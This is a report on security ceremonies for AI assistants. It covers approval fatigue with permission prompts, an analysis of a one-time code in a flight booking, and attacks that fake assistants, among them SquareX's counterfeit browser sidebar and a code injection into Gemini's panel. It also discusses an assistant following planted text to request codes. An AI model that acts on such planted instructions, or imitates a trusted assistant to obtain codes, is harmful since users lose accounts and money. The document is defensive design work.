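A prompt that people read carefully at first may lose its effect through *habituation*, the decline in attention to a message that a person sees often. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation in two experiments. In the first, they used brain imaging and eye tracking while people looked at security warnings on five consecutive workdays. Attention fell over the week, despite recovering partly overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings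 less and less.

Changing a warning's appearance each time it was shown slowed the decline in both experiments. The changes were as simple as a red background, a warning symbol, a jiggle or a zoom. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the BYU Marriott School of Business' summary of the research, reports that people heeded the varied warnings 20 percent more of the time.

Habituation can also spread from harmless messages to important ones. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, people who tune out ordinary notifications also tune out security warnings, even if they can consciously tell them apart. Making the warnings look different or having users respond to them differently reduces the effect. If an assistant asks for payment approval in the same chat bubbles it uses to announce finished errands, users are therefore likely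 to tune out the approval requests.

Changing a prompt's appearance makes it harder to ignore but also harder to recognise, which conflicts with the trusted path. If users expect the frame to jiggle or turn red, an unfamiliar frame is no longer suspicious. A designer could perhaps get some of both benefits by keeping the protected key or button constant and varying only how the screen presents the details. This is a guess, because Vance and colleagues did not test varied warnings against forgeries.

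**Approval prompts in a working assistant.** The best figures come from Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, which for a long time asked permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. A more informative comparison is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. Plans are fewer and easier to read, although they also leave more room for differences of taste.

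To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

Refusals of the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue can explain that decline, but not why roughly 83% approved the command early on. Similarly, Lee and Bauer's participants who had logged in only twice were not significantly better at refusing than those who had logged in five times. Showing fewer prompts should help, but it wouldn't prevent the approvals that happen before fatigue sets in.

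There are three reasons to doubt the exact figures. The testers worked in a throwaway environment, so, like Schechter and colleagues' role-players, they had nothing of their own to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. And Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. Even so, the true figure is probably not different enough from 13.6% to be reassuring.

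Many users had already turned off at least some permission requests. Anthropic's August figures show that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the assistant run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

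Anthropic interprets this partly as growing trust, and notes that experienced users also interrupt the assistant more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching the work instead of approving each step. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. User complaints also give reason for scepticism. Of 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed, 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little, typically by showing a command without its effect on the files.

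In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background, who are more typical users than programmers are. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

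The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. If fatigue were the main problem, fewer prompts should have made this group more careful. The rules themselves rarely caused the failures. People had mostly chosen "ask", and users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan's result doesn't refute approval fatigue, because the two designs also differed in other ways and 18 questions is few compared with the number in a long programming session. It suggests that people often approve things they never asked for, even when the questions are few and in plain language.

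### What carries over to assistants

These percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Schechter and colleagues used Internet Explorer 6, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues copied windows from Windows Vista and Windows 7, and people at the time typed passwords that would now often be filled in by a password manager or replaced by a passkey. Role-playing probably makes users look more careless than they are, while a laboratory setting, a consent form or a bonus for catching attacks can make them look more careful.

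In experiments with bank customers, online workers and students, a missing security sign rarely stopped people. A "verified request" badge on an assistant's messages would therefore do little against a fake that lacks it. If the host application can tell that something is wrong, it should block the request or show a warning, since 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts in Schechter and colleagues' study stopped when they saw a warning. The host can't warn users about a fake that arrives outside it, such as a text message, so they need a rule that makes the request itself suspicious. Participants who knew that their computer never asked for a password at that point had such a rule. An assistant that never asks for passwords in the chat would give its users a similar one, although none of these experiments tested whether ordinary people would learn and follow it.

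Assistants can also hold a conversation, unlike anything in these experiments. A single misspelled sentence about maintenance was enough to excuse a missing picture. An attacker who controls what the assistant writes could offer a reason that fits the user's task and answer doubts as they come up. The older experiments therefore probably understate this danger, and tests with actual assistants, such as Li and colleagues', are better evidence of it.

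Approval rates call for the most caution. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that research on permission prompts has mostly studied people outside software development, whereas the large counts of assistant approvals come from programmers clicking through shell commands. Someone who gets one payment request a week, such as 412 euros for a flight, is in a different position from a programmer facing the fiftieth command of the afternoon. The person paying can understand the amount, is spending their own money, and probably remembers the price, so they may well notice if the request is for 612 euros instead. They are less likely to notice the right amount going to the wrong recipient, because most people don't know what an airline's payment name should look like.

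## Ceremony analysis: treating the user as part of the protocol

The bank customers who typed their passwords after the padlock disappeared had an encrypted connection all along. The protocol, which is the fixed exchange of messages between their browser and the bank, worked correctly. Security engineers have good methods for proving that a protocol resists attack, but in these proofs they usually assume that the user will do the right thing.

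In 2007, Carl Ellison proposed that engineers include the user when they analyze a protocol. The Shostack + Friends Blog reproduces the summary of his paper, *Ceremony Design and Analysis*, in a post of the same title. A *ceremony* is a protocol together with the people, screens and physical steps it depends on. Some of these steps, such as a customer reading a web address aloud to a colleague or carrying a card to a cash machine, are called "out-of-band" because they happen outside the protocol's own messages. Ellison counts them as part of the ceremony, so engineers can design and check them with variants of the methods they already use for protocols. According to the summary, however, "some secure protocols imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure".

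*Ceremony Analysis*, by Radke, Boyd and colleagues, works through an example from Ellison's paper. A user follows a link that carries the bank's name but an attacker's address, and the browser displays only the name. The browser opens an encrypted connection to the attacker, who opens another to the bank, relays everything between them and reads the password. Both connections work as designed. Showing the address would help only a user who already knew the bank's address, and the airline's payment name raises the same difficulty.

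Ellison treats a person as a *node*, the term engineers use for a computer on a network. A node has a state (for a person, what they remember and believe), receives inputs and produces outputs. Engineers can write a computer's program, but they can only learn how a person will respond by watching what people do. Ellison regarded this research as the main job left in the field and wanted experimental psychologists or cognitive scientists to do it. The hospital's phishing training achieved little, which suggests that instructions don't control people as reliably as a program controls a computer.

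### How to analyse a ceremony

An analysis goes roughly like this:

1. List the nodes (people, programs and devices) and the channels between them. A screen is a channel, and so is a voice across a room.
2. Write down every message in order, including those that no computer sends, such as a user reading a code off a phone.
3. State what each node knows at each step. Nobody can check a name against one they have never seen.
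4. Give the attacker control of chosen channels, and decide whether that means reading messages, blocking them or writing new ones.
5. Let the person make mistakes, such as skipping a check or answering the wrong sender.
6. Redesign the step that failed and start again, because the new design may have a new weakness.

Radke and colleagues list typical faults to look for. Often each protocol is secure but nobody passes the critical information from one to the next, or the person gets too little information to decide correctly. They also warn that people will go through a security decision if it is the only way to reach their goal. For example, a user who wants a flight will answer whatever question the booking requires.

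Opera Mini, a phone browser they analysed, resembles an assistant that browses on a remote computer. Opera's servers fetched web pages on the phone's behalf, so they had to decrypt the bank's page and encrypt it again for the phone. This meant the servers could read the user's details, but the phone still displayed a padlock. Most users in an earlier study by the same team relied on the padlock when dealing with banks and shops, and presumed that only the website could read their details. An assistant that browses remotely also has a company's machines in the middle, and a padlock in the remote browser covers only the connection from there to the airline.

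### Layers, threats and deliberate mistakes

A later model divides a ceremony into layers, from the computer network up to society, that analysts can examine one at a time. *What Are the Threats?*, by Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues, credits the model to Bella and Coles-Kemp, who concentrated on the layer where a person interacts with a computer. They described the exchange between the interface and a *persona*, the role the user adopts towards it. In the flight booking, the airline's text message may cross the network intact while the user misjudges, at the interface, who wants the code. A colleague's remark that assistants always ask for codes belongs to the social layer and makes this mistake more likely.

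Protocol analysts traditionally assume a single attacker who controls the whole network, while everyone else follows the rules. *Towards a Multidisciplinary Framework for the Design and Analysis of Security Ceremonies* (Carlos, 2014) proposes an adaptive threat model for ceremonies that covers human and human-to-device channels as well as network ones. One of the cases is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices each display a number and their owners confirm that the numbers match. If both owners confirm whether or not the numbers match, an attacker between the devices succeeds. Carlos recommends that designers not rely on users to authenticate anybody.

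Sempreboni and colleagues go further and chart every combination of human and device behaviour. A person can act normally, make errors, deliberately depart from the rules, or do both. A device can be normal, buggy, malicious, or both buggy and malicious. One person with two devices therefore gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 threat models, and adding an outside attacker who deceives the person doubles the number to 128. The chart led them to a weakness in a Danish mobile commuter pass that can be exploited only when there is an outside attacker and the ticket holder's phone is malicious, a combination nobody had considered before.

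A user with an assistant and a phone also gives 64 combinations. An assistant that follows planted text doesn't fit the labels well, because its software is running as the developer built it. "Malicious" is probably the closest label, since Sempreboni and colleagues use it for devices that run code an attacker has injected.

Checking dozens of combinations by hand is tedious, so *X-Men*, by Sempreboni and Viganò, automates part of the work. Their program takes a formal description of a ceremony and changes the human's steps so that the person skips an action, replaces one message with another, or adds something. It then passes each altered version to Tamarin, a tool that searches protocols for attacks. Their running example is the Oyster card, which passengers on the London Underground touch on a reader at each end of a journey. A passenger who touches in with one card and out with another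 leaves two incomplete journeys and may pay two maximum fares of between £8.00 and £19.80 each.

When X-Men changes the passenger's steps, it also changes the exit gate's steps to match. Otherwise, if the description contains no reply to an unexpected card, the gate does nothing and the analysis finds no attack, although a real gate might accept the card. Some of the attacks found this way depend on invented replies and don't exist in the real system, so someone has to test the attacks on that system.

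*User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (Quamara and Viganò, 2025) applied X-Men to an AI receptionist intended for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. A visitor scans a QR code at a kiosk, receives a link by email, clicks it and gets a code for the turnstile. The paper added another kind of mistake, *disorder*, in which people do things in the wrong order. For example, a visitor scans the QR code again instead of clicking the link, and the kiosk accepts the second scan and sends another link.

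The table lists 12 altered ceremonies and marks at least one security goal as broken in nine of them. That count is doubtful because five of the nine are ceremonies in which the visitor skipped something, and according to the accompanying text, an unfinished ceremony doesn't break the goals. The analysis also leaves out attackers, misbehavior by the kiosk, and errors by the language model that runs the kiosk's conversation. Language model errors would be among the first things to include in an analysis of an assistant.

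### Making the habitual response the safe one

People answer familiar requests largely by habit. *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication* (Karlof, Tygar and Wagner, 2009) suggests using these habits instead of fighting them. In a *conditioned-safe ceremony*, the response that people learn through repetition also protects them during an attack. The idea draws on research into human error, including the *forcing function*, a feature that stops people from continuing until they complete a critical step. For example, many cash machines pay out only after the customer takes the card, so customers can't take the money and forget the card.

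The test case came from banking. *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols* (Karlof, Tygar and Wagner) explains that American regulators declared in October 2005 that a single factor, such as a password, was inadequate for high-risk transactions. Many banks then began to check whether the customer was using a known computer. To register a new one, the customer might answer challenge questions, such as the name of a first pet. The customer answers in the same way whether the bank or an impostor asks, and an impostor can then give the answers to the bank.

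Karlof and colleagues proposed that the bank email the customer a single-use link that registers the customer's own computer when clicked. To help an attacker, the customer would have to do something other than click the link, such as copy it into the attacker's page. A customer who clicks out of habit uses up the link, so the attacker can't use it. The design sensibly doesn't depend on the customer reading a warning, since an attacker would leave the warning out.

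Karlof and colleagues compared the two designs in a study of 200 people. They ran it outside the laboratory, deceived participants about what was happening and tried to make them feel that something was at risk, so the results should be more realistic than those of a classroom role-play. Email registration was significantly more secure than challenge questions against simulated attacks. This supports the principle, but challenge questions are a weak baseline, and a significant difference doesn't mean that email registration stopped most of the attacks.

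More recent evidence supports forcing functions. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,673 people played employees of a fictitious company. Before following an email link, they had to pick the right address from a list, highlight the domain (the part of the address that identifies the site), or retype the domain they expected to visit. A wrong answer triggered a warning. The tasks reduced successful phishing compared with an ordinary mailbox.

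In Lee and Bauer's experiment, by contrast, making people click a picture or copy a word from it gave little protection, probably because the simulated attacker controlled the page and could remove the task. A phishing email can't remove a task that the mail program imposes. For assistants, this suggests that a forcing function belongs in the fixed code of the host application or in the operating system, where neither the model nor a fake window can alter it.

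### The one-time code, worked through

At one point in the flight booking, the assistant asks the user for the code that the airline has texted to their phone. To keep the analysis to the code, suppose the assistant already has the airline password and the attacker has a stolen copy.

| Node | What it knows at the start | What it can send |
|---|---|---|
| User | That a booking is under way and questions may come | Anything the user can read or remember |
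| Assistant | The trip, the airline username and password | Messages to the user and the airline |
| Airline | The stored password and the user's phone number | Codes to the phone, access to whoever presents the password and the code |
| Phone | Nothing about the booking | Whatever text arrives, shown on its screen |
| Attacker | The stolen password, and which assistant the user has | Messages to the user and the airline |

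The attacker can put a message in front of the user but can't read the phone or break any encryption. These are modest powers.

| Step | Genuine run | Attacker's run | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the assistant for a flight | The same | The task starting |
| 2 | The assistant gives the airline the password | The attacker gives the airline the password | Nothing |
| 3 | The airline texts a code to the phone | The same | A real text from the airline |
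| 4 | The assistant asks for the code | The attacker asks for the code in a copy of the assistant's window | A request for the code |
| 5 | The user tells the assistant the code | The user tells the attacker the code | Their own reply |
| 6 | The assistant gives the airline the code | The attacker gives the airline the code | Nothing |
| 7 | The airline lets the assistant in | The airline lets the attacker in | A message that the booking is going ahead |

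The ceremony fails at step 4. In both runs, the user is waiting for a flight, has just received a real code from the real airline, and reads the same words in what looks like the same window. Because the user's inputs and state are identical, they have no basis for answering the two senders differently, however closely they pay attention. The only safe policy is to refuse every such request, but then the user doesn't get the flight.

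Small repairs help little. The airline could add "never share this code" to the text message, but the user has to ignore that advice to complete a genuine booking. Each successful booking therefore trains the user to ignore it, which is the reverse of a conditioned-safe ceremony. The message could also name the place where someone is signing in, but an unfamiliar location proves little because an assistant using a browser on a remote computer may sign in from one too. An unforgeable window would expose the copy, but not a request that planted text had led the real assistant to make.

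The ceremony is vulnerable because it requires a person to pass on a code that works for anyone who holds it. This seems to be one of the cases Ellison describes, in which the protocol is secure but nobody can make its ceremony secure. The redesign should therefore remove the code.

In a first attempt at the design, the assistant asks the airline for permission to make bookings for this customer, then tells the user to open the airline's own app on their phone. The user signs in there with a passkey and taps "Allow" on the request. The airline sends the permission straight to the assistant, and the user never handles a password or code.

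This fails when the analysis is repeated. The attacker can also ask the airline for permission, then send the user a copy of the message about opening the app. The user opens the genuine app, finds one genuine request waiting, as expected, and allows it. Displaying the assistant's name in the app may not help, because the attacker may have an account with the same product. The user still can't tell the two senders apart, and the mistake has moved from the code step to the "Allow" step.

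In the second attempt, the airline stops accepting requests for permission. Only the user can start the exchange, by opening the airline's app and choosing to connect their assistant. The phone's operating system then passes a single-use permission from the airline's app to the assistant's app on the same phone, and the assistant's app links it to the user's own account. The user never sees the permission, so they can't read it out to anyone.

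Suppose the attacker again sends a perfect copy of the message "Please open the airline's app and connect me." A user who obeys connects their own assistant, and the attacker gets nothing. The user no longer needs to identify the sender, because obeying out of habit is harmless in both runs. The operating system and the two apps have to work correctly, but the user doesn't have to trust the model's account of who is asking.

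The four kinds of human mistake give this design a further check:

| Mistake | Result | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Skip: the user never opens the app | No booking, and perhaps a higher fare later | None needed for security |
| Replace: the user connects an employer's airline account | The assistant books on the wrong account | Show the account name before connecting |
| Add: the user connects twice | An old permission stays active | Make each new permission cancel the last |
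| Disorder: the user connects long before asking for a flight | The assistant has access without a task | Make unused permissions expire |

If the airline still accepts a password and a texted code as a fallback, an attacker can bypass the new route and ask the user for the code. The user is then protected only if they remember, while hearing a plausible excuse, that a genuine assistant never asks for a code. It would be better to remove the fallback. *Out to Explore the Cybersecurity Planet* (2021) calls ceremonies that remove the human's choice "dictatorial". Waking an iPhone is not dictatorial by that standard, because the owner can turn off the lock. An airline that keeps the texted code for customers' convenience gives them a similar choice, but it also lets attackers keep asking for the code.

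If the airline removes the fallback, customers who lose their phones will need another way in. The airline also has to do work to support this design, whereas any assistant can ask for a texted code today. An assistant with permission to book can still follow an instruction planted in a page of airfares. The airline can reduce the damage by limiting the permission to searching and holding seats, so that the user decides separately whether to pay the 412 euros.

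### Objections to the method

Critics complain that these models oversimplify people. One reader of Shostack + Friends Blog mocked Ellison's wish to leave the modelling to psychologists and cognitive scientists, as if people behaved without any social context. X-Men also oversimplifies mistakes. It can model a person skipping a step, but not the colleague who recommended skipping it or an attacker who spends ten minutes persuading the person. In Lee and Bauer's study, some participants noticed that their picture was missing and believed the excuse, so their mistake wasn't just forgetting something.

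Sempreboni and colleagues deliberately leave out the reasons for human errors, because a designer needs to know if a mistake gives an attacker access to the account, whatever caused it. Quamara and Viganò add that statistical methods need data from each application and may not offer definitive guarantees, while a formal analysis covers every case in the model. They also point to work that tries to model users in slightly more detail. Basin and colleagues distinguish infallible, fallible and untrained users and have applied this distinction to codes sent by text message. Fila and Radomirović represent a distraction as a second ceremony running alongside the first.

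The reply is convincing for a case like step 4, where it is clear without any psychology that the user can't succeed. It is weaker when a designer has to choose between two imperfect ceremonies. For example, whether to keep the texted code as a fallback depends partly on how many users would stick to the rule "my assistant never asks for codes". Finding that number takes an experiment like Karlof and colleagues', because formal analysis can't produce it.

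Another problem, which Radke and colleagues raise themselves, is that each new use of a protocol is a new ceremony and needs its own analysis. A proof about a protocol is supposed to hold however people use it, but ceremony analysis lags behind what people actually do. Their example is smart-card driving licences, whose designers can't analyse a licence holder's dealings with a new third party until those dealings exist.

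Assistants make this much worse. Karlof and colleagues' emailed link is safe only if the customer is the one who reads the email. If an assistant has access to the inbox, anyone who can steer the assistant may be able to get the link before the customer clicks it. The bank hasn't changed anything, but the ceremony has a new node, so the old result no longer applies. An assistant may also connect to new tools and change its plan halfway through a task, so nobody can list all its ceremonies in advance.

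Even so, ceremony analysis has arguably been useful. Radke and colleagues found that it captured all the known flaws they investigated, and it also revealed flaws in a protocol that other researchers had proved secure for human use. Automation means that repeating the analysis takes less effort, and developers can use the attacks that X-Men finds to test the finished product. However, in 2020 Sempreboni and Viganò still described the field as "in its childhood", without widely recognised methods or comprehensive tools.

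For assistants, the practical answer is probably to limit the number of ceremonies. An assistant can be given any number of tasks, but the host application can restrict requests for secrets and decisions to a few fixed forms. MCP partly does this by keeping passwords out of its ordinary forms. Developers could then analyse each form once and repeat the analysis whenever they give the assistant a new channel, such as the user's text messages. Access to text messages would be easy to overlook, because an assistant that can read them doesn't need to ask the user for the airline's code.

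## Fake assistants

The analysis of the airline's one-time code assumed that an attacker could show the user a perfect copy of the assistant's window. In October 2025, the browser security company SquareX demonstrated such a copy of the *sidebar*, the chat panel that many browsers now keep beside the web page. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers*, the attack worked on two browsers built around an assistant, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas.

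### A counterfeit panel in the browser

For the attack to work, the user must first install a malicious extension or visit a website with a fake sidebar built into it. The extension is the greater danger because it works on every site. It needs permission to change web pages and store data, which rarely looks suspicious. CPO Magazine's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Attack* (2025), a reprint of SquareX's press release, points out that Grammarly and popular password managers need the same permissions. An attacker can also take over a legitimate extension that people have already installed.

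The extension draws its panel inside the web page and passes the user's questions to a real language model. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* explains that most answers are therefore genuine, and the extension alters only those on topics the attacker chose in advance. In SquareX's three examples, the altered answers led to a fake login page, a site that requested broad access to the user's Google account, and a command that gave the attacker control of the computer. Users can't expose the fake by asking it questions, because it answers about as well as the real assistant.

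An extension that can change every page can generally also read what people type there, so it could steal the airline password without the fake panel. The panel is more useful for getting the user to do what the extension can't, such as running a command or fetching a code from a phone.

A browser extension can't draw over the browser's own toolbar. If the browser has an assistant button there, pressing it should open the real assistant panel, much as Ctrl+Alt+Del brings up the real Windows sign-in screen. But extensions can add their own icons to the toolbar, so the user has to know which button belongs to the browser.

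SquareX reported the attack to Perplexity and had received no reply when it published on 16 October, according to SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack*. SquareX also told OpenAI. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI had announced that Atlas's agent can't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. These safeguards limit the real agent, so they do little against a fake one that persuades the user to act.

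SquareX had a commercial interest in publicizing the attack, since its own page, *AI Sidebar Spoofing*, presents the company's browser extension as the solution. Zscaler (2026), a larger security company, bought SquareX in February. The press release also overstated the findings slightly. It named Safari among the browsers the researchers had shown to be vulnerable, but SquareX's page mentions tests only on Comet, Atlas, Brave, Edge and Firefox. SecurityWeek reports that Perplexity objected to another of SquareX's demonstrations against Comet, although it issued a patch. The central claim is still believable, because an extension with permission to change a page can draw anything on it. It is unclear whether criminals use the technique, which Kaspersky, another seller of security software, called "currently only theoretical" in November 2025.

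Browser makers have since concentrated on other problems. When Google set out its plans for Chrome in December 2025, Parker described prompt injection as the main new threat to browser agents. Google Cloud says that Google gave organizations a better view of extensions in 2026. That may help companies find malicious extensions, but it doesn't help people at home. No browser maker appears to have announced a defense against counterfeit panels. Such a defense would be difficult to build, since ad blockers and password managers also change pages.

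### Look-alike apps and extensions

Criminals made heavy use of AI brands in 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that someone had set up an imitation of DeepSeek's V4 project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, within hours of the Chinese company previewing the model in April. The imitation had DeepSeek's logo and genuine test results, and it ranked above the official page for one Bing search. Its "installer" was malware that steals information, and the first victim downloaded it about four hours later. Microsoft found the same malware under names borrowed from GPT-5.5, Claude Code and other products.

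Many other reports describe similar attacks. *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes information stealers posing as Perplexity, Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Microsoft (2026) analysed a browser extension called "Search for perplexity ai", which redirected people's searches. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes ads that imitated the three assistants to obtain passwords and one-time codes, because the criminals wanted advertisers' accounts.

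A fake app can copy the name, icon and layout of the real one, but it can't show the user's old conversations or the flight booking in progress, at least at first. The missing history is weak protection because users have to notice that it's missing, as they did with the banks' pictures. If a user types a password into the fake app, the attacker may be able to sign in and fetch the real history.

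A fake assistant can run on the real assistant's website, so even a correct web address can mislead users. OpenAI lets people build and share versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, which run on chatgpt.com. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that attackers created one called "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official model. Whatever people typed, it replied that ChatGPT was having problems and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a fake security check that got them to install malware. During the chat, the browser correctly showed that they were on ChatGPT's site.

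The security company Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected with the fake security check but could confirm only two that began with the custom GPT. OpenAI reportedly removed one such GPT on 25 September, and researchers found another on 27 September.

Attackers have used Claude's website in the same way. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a campaign in July that hit more than 29 organisations. It began with a fake download page for Claude's desktop app. The attackers published it on claude.ai as an *artifact*, a small page or program that users can make with Claude and share. Anthropic labels every public artifact "Content is user-generated and unverified." The label also appears on thousands of harmless pages, so people probably learn to ignore it.

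Victims often reached these pages through search results. Push Security found that people had reached malicious shared chats after searching for "chatgpt" or a misspelling of it. Users can avoid such results by opening the assistant from an installed app or a bookmark.

In most of these cases the attackers imitated a company or a product. None involved an impostor interrupting a task the user's real assistant was doing, as in the flight booking. "Plus 5.6" came closest, because its victims thought they were talking to ChatGPT.

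### Messages and phone calls

An assistant that keeps working after the user has closed the laptop may need to reach them by email or through a chat app. Whoever sets up an account chooses the name and picture that appear on its messages, so an attacker can copy the assistant's. In May 2026, Microsoft detected emails from a sender called "ChatGPT" that told recipients to update their payment details within seven days or lose their paid subscription. The campaign behind them sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day. In April, another campaign had targeted more than 2,000 organisations under names such as "Anthropic Teams", claiming that the recipient's Claude account had broken the rules.

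An impostor usually can't send email from the company's real address if the mail provider checks where messages come from. But many mail programs show the sender's name prominently and hide the address, especially on phones. In a chat app, an impostor normally can't write in the user's existing conversation with the assistant and has to start a new one. Text messages are less dependable because senders can forge the name on a text, and the phone may then put the forged message in the genuine conversation.

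On a phone call, an attacker can falsify the caller's number. The attacker can also imitate the assistant's voice, and samples of it are easier to get than recordings of a relative, because millions of people hear it. A caller who knows details of the task, such as a 412-euro fare, may be the real assistant, but an attacker who has read the user's email could know them too. It is safer to hang up and check the request in the assistant's app.

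### The shared voice of a smart speaker

Amazon's Alexa was an early assistant that used one voice for many parties. Outside developers can add functions, called *skills*, and had published more than 47,000 by 2019. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 people (103 university students and 134 Mechanical Turk workers). They first asked whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says, and 62.4% thought it does.

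The researchers then explained the difference between Amazon's own functions and third-party skills, and played recordings of both. They had made some of the skills themselves, including one that pretended to set parental controls and one that announced a problem with the Wi-Fi. The table compares all the participants with the 41 who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day. The last two results come from questions asked before the explanation.

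| Response | Everyone | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Took the fake Wi-Fi message for a real one | 88.6% | 92.7% |
| Recognised the "parental controls" skill as third-party | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Recognised a baseball scores skill as third-party | 33.3% | 22.0% |
| Thought only Amazon learned a name told to a third-party bedtime story skill | 41.4% | 56.1% |
| Knew that only Amazon learned of an item added to an Amazon cart | 46.8% | 65.9% |

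Major and colleagues were surprised that frequent users were more likely to mistake a third-party skill for one of Amazon's. The shopping cart result suggests that frequent users answered "Amazon" more often in general, which made them right about the cart and wrong about the bedtime story. Experience had taught them to trust the device as a whole, but not to distinguish Amazon's features from third-party skills. The group had only 41 people, so the smaller differences mean little (4.9% is two people).

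Alexa users couldn't tell from the voice whether Alexa or a skill was speaking, because Alexa read the skill developer's words in its usual voice. The light on the device didn't change either when a skill took over. Users had only the content of the message to go on, and they judged it by whether it seemed reasonable. A message about Wi-Fi seemed genuine because a speaker needs Wi-Fi. Some participants insisted that they had heard the message before, although the researchers had invented it.

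By contrast, 79.7% recognised that a *Jeopardy* quiz skill, which used the voice of the television show's host, Alex Trebek, was not Amazon's. The voice may well have helped them, but so may the famous name. The researchers had also intended this to be one of the easier examples.

The participants only listened to recordings, so the survey doesn't show how many would have followed the instructions at home. But they were probably better informed than most owners, because they had just read an explanation of third-party skills. The researchers also discarded the answers of 51 people who failed attention checks, some of which tested understanding of that explanation.

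When asked what they could do by voice, 88.6% of participants correctly answered that they couldn't change their Amazon password. Most were wrong about other functions, such as muting the device, so they hadn't learned Alexa's rules in detail. They presumably knew from experience elsewhere that people enter passwords on a screen. A rule that an assistant never asks for a password aloud could build on that expectation.

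### What the remedies prove

Designers have four main ways to make an impostor stand out, and each proves a different kind of identity.

| Remedy | What it proves if it works |
|---|---|
| Reserved screen area | The browser or operating system drew this part of the screen |
| Signed app | The holder of a particular certificate signed this file, and nobody has altered it since |
| Verified sender | The message came from an account that the mail or chat service has checked |
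| Distinct voice | The platform is speaking, and not an outside skill |

**Reserved screen areas** are an old idea in browsers. In *The Line of Death* (2017), the browser engineer Eric Lawrence describes the line between the browser's own controls and the web page's area. He writes of the page area, "Nothing in this area is to be believed." Chromium is the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and its *Security Considerations for Browser UI* therefore advises developers to place trustworthy messages above the line or at least overlapping it. A sidebar that visibly joined the toolbar would follow this rule, and a panel drawn inside the page couldn't reproduce the join, but users would still have to look for the join.

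Users can't identify their assistant by its panel's position either. Chrome for Developers' *chrome.sidePanel* explains how Google lets extensions show their own content in Chrome's real side panel. Only a label that an extension can't change would show users whether the panel belongs to the assistant or to an extension.

Attackers can also put their own content inside a reserved area. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with basic permissions could insert code into the panel of Gemini, Google's assistant in Chrome. A user who pressed the genuine button could then see an attacker's phishing page in the genuine panel. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing browser, but Google reproduced the problem.

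Phones have less room for reserved areas. CSS-Tricks quotes Lawrence's view that they have "no trustworthy pixels", so any app can imitate another app or the operating system.

**Signed apps** prove the least to a user who doesn't know what name to expect on the certificate. The name may also be fraudulent. On 13 March 2026, a campaign advertising an "Awesome AI Windows plugin" targeted over 66,000 devices with malware that had a valid signature. A criminal signing service had obtained the certificate from Microsoft by deception. Microsoft has revoked more than a thousand certificates that it attributes to this service, but revocation helps only after someone has discovered the abuse.

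Attackers often find it easier to avoid the signature check. In August, Microsoft (2026) described a web page that offered a Mac download and showed a forged "Verified Publisher" badge. The badge was a picture on the page, below the line of death. Visitors who believed it copied and ran a command, which bypassed some of the checks that macOS applies to downloaded apps. Signatures work best for people who install apps only from an official store and never paste in commands. Kaspersky notes that even official stores let some malicious extensions through.

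**Verified senders** address the false display names in the ChatGPT and Anthropic emails. The mail or chat service checks that an account belongs to the company, then puts a mark beside its name. A fake can leave out the mark, just as it could leave out the banks' pictures.

A more awkward problem is that the company may use one account to send messages for many assistants. If assistants can message other people for their users, an attacker can become a customer and have their own assistant write to the victim, with the company's mark beside the request. The mark would correctly identify the company, but the user also needs to know that the message comes from their own assistant. A better design would have the user open the conversation from the assistant's app while signed in. The chat service would then reserve that conversation for messages tied to the user's account and deliver all other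 messages separately. This would not stop an attacker who has taken over the user's account.

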